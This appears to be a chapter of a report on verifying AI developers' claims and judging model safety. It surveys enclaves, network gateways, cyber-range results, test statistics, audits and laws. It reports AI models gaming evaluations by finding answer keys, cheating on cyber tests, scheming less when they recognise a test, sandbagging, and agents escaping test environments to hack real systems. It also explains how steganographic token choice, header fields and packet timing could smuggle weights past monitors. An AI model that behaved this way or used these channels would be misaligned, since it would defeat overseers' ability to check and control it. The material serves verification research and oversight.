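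*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a second pilot, in which outside evaluators tested one of Google DeepMind's proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

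This time both sides also had code to hide, but each needed to know that the other's code would not send its secrets out. The design lets each side black out parts of its code while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can transmit data. Google's software relied on proprietary components that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could check. Trask and colleagues also disclose in their 2026 report that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and that outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system from its source code.

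AVERI was therefore hiding its questions from Google, which owned the machines, supplied the unchecked code and vouched for the enclave. This setup still protects well against questions accidentally ending up in training data, one of the pilot's main concerns. An auditor who suspected Google of deliberate cheating would need stronger protection.

### A cluster with two sets of guards

As an alternative that relies less on the chip company, Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The verifier supplies the computers and guards them against tampering. The developer guards the room around them, with staff who block radio signals and unauthorised cables, supervise the operators and make sure nobody walks out with a storage device.

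A check of a training run would go like this:

1. At the time of training, the developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript and keeps the transcript itself.
2. The verifier later chooses which parts to examine.
3. The developer loads those parts into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster re-runs them, or carries out other tests that the two sides have agreed.
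5. Only "pass" or "fail" leaves the room.

A single pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information. The weights of Llama 3 405B contain about 6.5 trillion bits, so a verifier that misused 1,000 checks a day to extract them would need about 18 million years. Smaller secrets are much easier to extract. If a developer's rivals had narrowed one of its settings down to 1,000 possibilities, they could identify it with ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The developer therefore needs to know what each test computes, but a verifier is more likely to catch forged transcripts if it keeps some tests secret. The two sides would have to compromise, perhaps by letting the developer examine secret tests after the transcript's hashes are fixed but before the tests run.

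The cluster also has to be big enough. Re-running 59 of 1,000 segments of Llama 3 405B's training would take 1,000 H100 chips about two months, so a verifier with a small cluster would have to use lighter tests or re-run fewer segments.

Even the verifier may not trust the chips it brings, since it probably did not make them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests splitting the work between two devices. A fast but untrusted chip repeats the computation without receiving the developer's declared result, so a corrupt chip can't fake a match. A much simpler device, which the verifier can examine thoroughly, then compares the two results.

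### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1987, when they agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. It was still assembling a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from the outside. Both missiles travelled in closed canisters. Inspectors with full access to the factory could have told them apart, but they would also have learned how the Soviet Union built its missiles.

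The treaty instead allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live near the plant and watch what came out. They could patrol the perimeter and measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray machine showed them the size of the second stage inside a canister, which was enough to distinguish the two missiles. They could also look inside an opened canister eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II, which the treaty also banned. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections generally, the host country's escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout.

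In March 1990, Soviet officials sent missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them, because the two sides disagreed over how to use the X-ray machine. They settled the dispute, and monitoring continued for the full 13 years that the treaty allowed.

The arrangement worked because a few crude measurements were enough to identify a forbidden missile, and because a missile more than 15 metres long could hardly leave except by the gate. Software is harder to check because a forbidden model can be exactly the same size as a permitted one, and a copy of its weights can leave through a cable. A model can also do valuable work inside the data centre and send out only a short answer, whereas a missile is no use until it leaves the factory.

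The instruments are also harder to trust, because a device that inspects network traffic is itself a computer, which is harder to check than a set of scales that each side can take apart. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

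### A gateway without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues also propose monitoring traffic as it enters and leaves a data centre, but without any processor that both sides have to trust. Their gateway sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is normally no longer encrypted. It works on packets, the small units in which networks send data. Each packet has a payload, such as part of a chatbot's answer, and a header with addresses and other delivery information.

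1. **Shared random numbers.** The developer and the verifier each have a device that commits to a secret number. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can steer the result as long as its opponent chose at random.
2. **Cleaning the headers.** Some header fields can take almost any value, so a cheat could use them to carry a message. For example, someone who chose between port numbers 5000 and 5001 on 1,000 connections a second could pass about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites these fields with the shared random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
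3. **Fixing the timing.** Pauses between packets could also spell out a message. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. **Hashing the contents.** A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the payloads. Only the hashes go to the verifier, along a separate optical fibre.
5. **Watching the watcher.** A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything on that fibre. The developer recalculates the hashes to make sure that they contain nothing else. It also re-sends them on its own schedule, in case the verifier's processor is hiding a message in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the developer has not altered them.
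6. **Checking later.** The verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer takes the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

Each side relies on its own processors and uses the splitters to check the other's. The only parts that both must trust are simple optical components that do no computing. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a developer that has misreported 0.1% of its records.

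Hashes can reveal secrets. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up every word of the answer. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing many tokens together to prevent this.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of what such a data centre costs. Stock exchanges already use similar recorders, and other researchers have built devices that clean headers at full network speed, but nobody has yet built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and want specialists to try to break it.

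Its main technical weakness is the model's output. A language model usually picks each token partly at random from several likely ones, and a cheat could choose tokens that spell out a hidden message. Re-running the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this, but rounding differences let some go undetected. Cankaya and colleagues use results from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) to estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per chip per second could therefore leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Pretending that chips had failed and choosing when to cut answers short would add only about 1,000 bits a day.

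Exact repeatability would close the larger leak. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes an advanced model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. The gateway would still depend on physical security, because someone cheating could try to send signals by radio or through the power lines.

### Counting the bits that nobody can explain

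*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a check that works without a perfect match. The verifier records hashes of the encrypted traffic and occasionally picks an output at random. The developer must then show that a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, predicts that output well. The output can contain no more hidden information than the computation fails to predict.

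In information theory, if the permitted computation gave the actual token a probability *p*, the token contains log₂(1/*p*) bits of unexplained information. The table below gives this amount for a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The last column assumes that the cheat controls all the output of the same 200,000-chip cluster.

| Probability given to each actual token | Unexplained bits per token | Unexplained bits in a 1,000-token answer | Time to leak one terabyte |
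|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 131,072 (no prediction) | 17 | 17,000 | 20 minutes |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 90% | 0.152 | 152 | 1.5 days |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14.5 | 16 days |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Never by this route |

If a developer replaced some of the model's tokens with a coded message, the change would be detectable. A token with a one-in-a-million probability under the permitted computation adds about 20 bits, so ten of them in one answer would add about 200. The developer also must not pick the random numbers, because otherwise it could keep trying new ones until the model's unaltered answer happened to contain the message.

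The table also shows that good prediction may not be enough for a very large cluster. Even with 99% prediction accuracy, a model could leak out in just over two weeks. The verifier would have to demand near-perfect prediction, limit the cluster's total output or detect the hidden work by other means.

The proposal offers three ways to repeat the computation without exposing secrets. The developer can repeat it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside one the developer controls, or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof. All three are still designs, and the proposal only sketches a plan for a prototype.

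A limit on unexplained bits makes smuggling out a whole model slow, but some valuable results are tiny. If a hidden job spent a month finding the best of 1,000 chemical designs, the answer would fit in ten bits. Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every such message is probably futile, so the verifier would also need to look for the hidden computation.

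## Judging whether the verified model is safe

If every earlier check has succeeded, the verifier has a fingerprint of the model's weights, knows what data and computing produced them, and has found no sign of another large run. It still doesn't know whether the model will hurt anyone. To judge that, it has to test the model, prove something about it, or build an argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

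### Keeping the result attached to the model

A dishonest developer could send one model for testing and serve another to its customers. To prevent this, the verifier can hash the weights at the time of the test and check the hash again wherever the model is in use. If the model runs in a secure enclave, the chip can include the hash in its signed report. Otherwise, the verifier can recompute a sample of customers' answers with the tested weights. If the computation is exactly repeatable, an answer from a different model would almost never match. If the developer used a substitute model for 1% of answers, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Both methods depend on the equipment being trustworthy.

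A hash of the weights is not enough, because customers use a whole system that includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, and filters that block dangerous requests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour as the product of the model, the software around it and the context. A chatbot that can answer some chemistry questions becomes a different hazard when its developer lets it order supplies online, even though its weights have not changed.

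The verifier needs a list of the changes that should void a safety result. If it hashed the entire system instead, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would void every result. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave examples of changes that matter: new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and features that let customers fine-tune the model themselves. It also listed outside events, such as new agent software or the discovery of a way round the safeguards, so a result can expire even if the developer has changed nothing.

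Fine-tuning is a particular problem for models that anyone can download. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. The verifier's result covers only the original file, not the versions other people make from it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as company governance, and check again after a new release or a serious incident. In between, they would use software to monitor the running system for changes.

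### Why a test can reveal an ability but not rule it out

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. In 2026, models clearly failed at this task and, within months, clearly succeeded.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results for The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. By May, according to AISI, a newer version had solved Cooling Tower three times.

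AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results for three OpenAI models.

| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
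| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a machine with network access but no login details. It was told to recover the stored hash of the administrator's password for the research division and given no other guidance. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes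 and cost about $50, on a range that AISI had spent five months building (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their ability. Zorz adds that no security staff were watching, that one of Windows' protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the software updates dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began with a foothold, so in the next version AISI will test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

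The results show that both Astra models can take over a small, hardened network in these conditions, and a single success would have been enough to show it. They do not establish that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures establish much less. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Every negative result has this weakness, because a model can fail for reasons that a determined user would remove. The most common reason is a limit on computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve. The Decoder reports that success rates rose by up to 25% across seven benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges when it reached AISI's limit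 of 100 million tokens.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game in which auditors tried ten methods of detecting it.

The verifier can strengthen a negative result by raising the budget until the scores stop improving, training the model on similar tasks, and having experts help it past the step where it got stuck to see whether it can do the rest. It should also compare its budget with an attacker's. At $168 a run, a criminal group with $1 million could pay for about 6,000 attempts at something like Zero Energy. A verifier that stopped after ten would know little about what the group could achieve.

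A model's successes need checking too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a file the examiner left behind has shown a different ability from the one the examiner wanted to measure. Examiners can usually tell whether a model cheated by reading the log of what it did, but the log of a 15-hour run is very long.

OpenAI's wording shows how a developer can report both kinds of result carefully. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the models "were unable" to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets in its cybersecurity testing, which describes an outcome rather than a limit on what the models could ever do. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out its highest cyber rating, "Critical". A model can reach that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given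 only a general goal. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating, and AISI's results support it.

### How much a clean record is worth

Some tests measure how often a model does something harmful. For example, an examiner might send a chatbot thousands of requests for help with a crime and count each time it complies as a failure.

Suppose the examiner runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

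(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the model failed more often than that, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in those trials. But a model that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about 1,000 times in a million, and a popular chatbot can answer a million questions in an hour.

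| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million | 1 |

The same arithmetic applies to attempts at a cyber range. Ten failed attacks would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's record of 12 successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. An examiner would need about 300 failed attempts to rule out a 1% success rate. At $168 each, those attempts would cost around $50,000, which is affordable, but ruling out a rate of one in a million the same way would cost about $500 million.

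Whether a low rate of harmful answers is acceptable depends on the harm. A rude answer once in a thousand requests is a nuisance, but a working recipe for a nerve agent at the same rate would be a disaster, and someone who wants the recipe can keep asking.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and the examiner recognises every failure. Requests made by rewording the same 30 questions are not independent. In the worst case, 3,000 of them count as only 30 trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If the trials are independent but the scoring software misses half of the failures, the bound is 2 in 1,000.

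A developer can get a clean test record by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the result of one that passes. Suppose it has ten versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 40%. The records of the training run show the verifier how many versions existed, so it can ask for every test result.

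The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the examiner never tried, such as requests in an unusual language, and the model fails on a tenth of them. That would add 1,000 failures per million uses, and no number of trials of the original kind would reveal them. An attacker makes the problem much worse by looking for requests that work instead of picking them at random. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many subjects) even for the best-defended systems. If one such prompt exists and is missing from the 3,000 trials, the bound does not limit how often the model fails for someone who finds it.

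### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models also sometimes behave differently in tests, even though no engineer programmed them to.

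Vishwarupe and colleagues collect evidence that AI models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, because the questions were unusually specific and had many conditions. It then found the answer key online and used it. Anthropic has also examined models' internal activity with a method that translates it into words. It found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Explicit remarks about being tested are less common, appearing in about 9% of the transcripts in one test of Claude Opus 4.7.

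A model's ability to recognise a test matters to the verifier only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can change behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, which trained models not to scheme, or pursue goals covertly. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour fell after the training, but that the models also reasoned more about their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the experimenters suppressed the reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they added such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models treating the situation as a test.

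More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation later that year, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A sealed environment reduces that risk but gives the model another clue that it is being tested.

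#### Restricting the claim

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed an audit procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). It takes a safety claim and narrows it to what the tests support. The central quantity is the "evaluation differential", the gap between how often a behaviour occurs in tests and how often it occurs in ordinary use:

ED = P_T − P_D

Here P_T is the rate in test-like conditions and P_D is the rate in deployment-like conditions, when real customers are using the model. An average over both cannot reveal the gap between them. If tests and real use each make up half of the sample, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all real use scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

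A TRACE audit has the following steps:

1. The auditor writes down the exact claim, the behaviour it concerns, how to score it and what result would count as safe.
2. The auditor prepares two sets of conditions, one like a test and one like ordinary use. Independent raters try to tell them apart, which helps to identify the clues that might give a test away.
3. The auditor gathers other signs of recognition, such as remarks by the model or, if the developer allows it, measurements of its internal activity.
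4. The auditor runs the same tasks in both conditions and calculates the gap, then removes the clues one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. The auditor rewrites the claim and publishes it beside the original.

The rewriting depends on the kind of claim. A claim that a model *can* do something stays the same, because doing it once in a test is enough to prove it. Vishwarupe and colleagues call such claims "stable". A claim about how *often* a behaviour occurs in real use becomes weaker, or "degraded". If nobody can measure the gap, the claim is "undetermined" until someone can.

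The most worrying category is "inverted", where the test result suggests the opposite of the truth. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If other evidence shows that the model schemes 20 percentage points less in tests than in use, the differential is −20 points and the rate in use is 5% − (−20%) = 25%. The developer's claim is then false, even though the test result seems to support it.

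Under TRACE, the OpenAI and Apollo result would support the claim that training reduced covert behaviour in the reported tests, but not that the reduction carries over to real use, because nobody has measured how often covert behaviour occurs there.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied TRACE only to published incidents, and they acknowledge several limits. Developers could train models to ignore the known clues without changing the underlying behaviour. Some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no realistic version to compare them with. Whoever defines "ordinary use" also greatly influences the answer, so Vishwarupe and colleagues do not want the developer to define it alone.

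The fourth step has another difficulty. The audit measures the gap by comparing the model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in a situation it is supposed to take for real use. If the model recognises both as tests, it will behave equally well in both, and the gap will appear to be zero. The raters do not fully solve this, because a model may notice clues that people miss. A large measured gap is therefore a good reason to withdraw a claim, but a small one supports the claim only modestly. Records of real use after release are better evidence, though any harm may already have happened by then.

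### Proving that a model is safe

When a verifier cannot rely on tests, searching the weights for hidden flaws may also fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's trainer can plant flaws that no efficient inspection can find. A verifier that suspects sabotage therefore needs control over how the model is made or limits on what it is allowed to do.

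One research programme aims for a mathematical guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with three additional parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what its designers are uncertain about.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In this programme the word means a piece of software, not a regulator or an auditor.

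An insulin pump makes a simple example. The world model says that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood glucose by at most 3 millimoles per litre. The specification says that glucose must never fall below 4. If the current level is *g*, the software never gives more than (*g* − 4)/3 units. The lowest level that can result is

g − 3 × (g − 4)/3 = 4

so the pump meets the specification for every starting level of 4 or more. At a level of 10, for example, it gives at most 2 units, and glucose falls no lower than 4.

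#### The case for it

A proof of this kind covers every situation in the world model, including those that no examiner thought of trying. It holds however rare the trigger for a failure is, and even if the system can recognise a test. A specification can also be probabilistic. For example, it might require the chance of harm to stay below one in a million a year, which would take about three million trials without harm to support by testing.

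The programme also does not require anyone to understand the AI, because the proof can apply to a simpler program that stands between the AI and the world and blocks any action not shown to be safe. For example, an AI might design new settings for a power grid, and the simpler program would let them through only if the AI also supplied a proof that no line would overload. As in the interactive proofs of 1985, one party finds the proof, which may be extremely hard, and the other checks it, which is easy.

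Until recently, the work of writing proofs was a serious obstacle. *seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the core of an operating system met its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. In 2026, AI models proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and wrote some of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. AI may soon make it easy to write proofs about software that would have taken too much work in 2009. People who rely on a checked proof do not have to trust the AI that wrote it, because a false step would fail the check.

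#### The difficulty of saying what to prove

These successes do little to advance the other two parts of the programme. Mathematicians had stated the conjectures exactly, often decades before an AI proved them, but nobody has stated exactly what it means for a general-purpose chatbot to do no unacceptable harm. Such a statement would have to cover bad medical advice, help with weapons and the effect of years of flattery on a lonely person, and the world model would have to predict how people respond to all of them.

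A valid proof based on a wrong world model can be worse than none, because it encourages people to stop looking for problems. If the patient has been exercising, a unit of insulin may lower glucose by 4 instead of 3. The pump still gives 2 units at a level of 10, and glucose falls to 2, which is dangerously low, even though the proof contains no mistake. Zero Energy had a similar flaw. A proof that its network was secure would have relied on the designers' plan, which assumed that outsiders could not pose as internal machines. The router made that assumption false, and both Astra models succeeded in that network.

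Scale is also a problem. A mathematical conjecture may have a proof of a few hundred pages, but a network with hundreds of billions of weights may have a desirable property without any proof short enough to find or check. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about such networks, which nobody designed to be easy to reason about.

Supporters of the programme can answer much of this. A world model does not need to be complete if it errs on the side of caution. The pump's designers could assume that a unit lowers glucose by up to 6, although the doses would then often be too small. The specification can also be narrow, since "this laboratory will never make a sequence on this list of viruses" is far easier to state than "this laboratory is harmless" and still worth proving. AI could help experts write world models, just as it now helps write proofs. Every argument for safety depends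 on assumptions about the world, with or without a proof, but here the assumptions are at least written down where an outsider can dispute them.

That is a good answer for systems with a limited job, such as a pump, a power grid or a piece of security software, but much less convincing for a general assistant, because a cautious world model would have to rule out most of what makes the assistant useful. Verifiers may benefit first from proofs about their own equipment. Proofs could remove many programming errors from the firmware, enclaves and network recorders they rely on, since engineers can specify fairly precisely what those devices should do.

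### Building a safety case

Neither tests nor proofs can establish that a general-purpose model is safe, so developers and regulators need a way to combine incomplete evidence. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases for this. In 2024, AISI defined a safety case for AI as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The safety case's author starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each.

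The simplest version is an argument that the model cannot cause the harm. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyberattacks in November 2024. Someone using the template lists the ways the model could enable a serious attack, chooses tasks that any such attack would require, and shows that the model fails at them even when skilled examiners try hard to make it succeed. Because the argument relies on these failures, it has all the weaknesses of negative results.

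OpenAI can no longer make the inability argument for GPT-6.2 Astra, at least for attacks like those on Zero Energy. It has to argue instead that safeguards will stop people from using the ability. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released the model with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cyber requests and keeps a more permissive version for approved security specialists, whose use it still monitors. AISI's Zero Energy tests don't show how well those measures work, because AISI ran the model without its safeguards.

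A hypothetical safety case for a model of this kind might make the following claim: for the next 90 days, ordinary customers of the company's own service who try to obtain a complete attack on a hardened network will succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts of the kinds tested. Four smaller claims would support it:

1. The system that customers use is the one that the examiners tested. The evidence is a hash of the weights, system prompt, tools and filters, which the verifier compares with signed reports from the running service.
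2. The safeguards hold. Skilled attackers made 3,000 independent attempts using every known type of method, and none succeeded.
3. The result is not an effect of test recognition. Examiners disguised some of the attempts as ordinary use, and those did not succeed either.
4. Nothing has happened to void the result. The company reports changes to the model and its tools, and the verifier watches for newly published jailbreaks.

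A critic can challenge each of the four claims separately. For example, the attackers may have had the same training and missed the same methods, or there may have been too few disguised attempts. Small doubts about each claim also add up. If a reviewer was 95% confident in each claim, and the claims were independent, the reviewer should be only 81% confident that all four held, though these numbers would be rough guesses.

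The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular answer. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the work was careless and missed the hazards that mattered, partly because most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying must be safe. For AI, someone other than the developer therefore has to try seriously to find flaws in the safety case, with access to the underlying evidence.

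Even then, a reviewer has to accept some things on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A safety case should therefore list the developer's good faith among its assumptions.

The table below compares claims that someone might make on the basis of the Zero Energy results.

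| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in the attempts made. | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cannot take over a hardened network. | No. A larger budget or better prompting might change the result. |
| Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small hardened network if it starts with a foothold and nobody is watching. | Yes |
| Customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into large companies. | No. The test had no safeguards, no active defenders and a much smaller network. |
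| GPT-5.6 Sol is safe. | No. The test covered one kind of harm, and the claim names no users, conditions or acceptable rate. |

Nobody can check the last claim as written. Once its author specifies the harm, the users, the conditions and the rate, a verifier can at least say what evidence would count against it.

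## What current and proposed laws ask a verifier to confirm

A verifier can confirm that a developer obeyed a government rule, that it followed its own plan, or that its model is safe. Most lawmakers have chosen one of the first two. The EU's AI Act lets a regulator evaluate models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit. Two newer California laws regulate the auditors. Under two proposals in the US Congress, licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's plan is good enough.

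| Law or proposal | Position in late 2026 | What an outside verifier confirms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Compliance, or the risk a model poses, when the Commission decides to look |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit required |
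| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | That the developer met its duties on safety planning, including following its own plan |
| California SB 813 | Signed; approval criteria due by January 2028 | The risks of an AI system, if somebody chooses to pay for an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
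| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | That the developer followed its plan, and that the plan is adequate |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | That the developer followed its plan; for the very largest developers, also that the plan is adequate |

### A European regulator that can test the model

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Unless that argument succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

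On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can restrict a model's market access and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model to find out whether the developer complied, if the developer's documents do not show this clearly enough. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, even if the developer appears to have kept every rule. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model or its source code. Of the laws now in force, the Act comes closest to having a public authority check safety. But the Commission evaluates only the models it chooses, and it issues no certificate for the rest.

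An early test of these powers may involve accidents during development. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

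Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission has at least two possible replies. First, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that stem from a model's *development*, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do, and nobody planned for these agents to escape, which weakens the second reply. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a model that is on sale but not the accident that showed it was dangerous.

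### Published plans in California and New York

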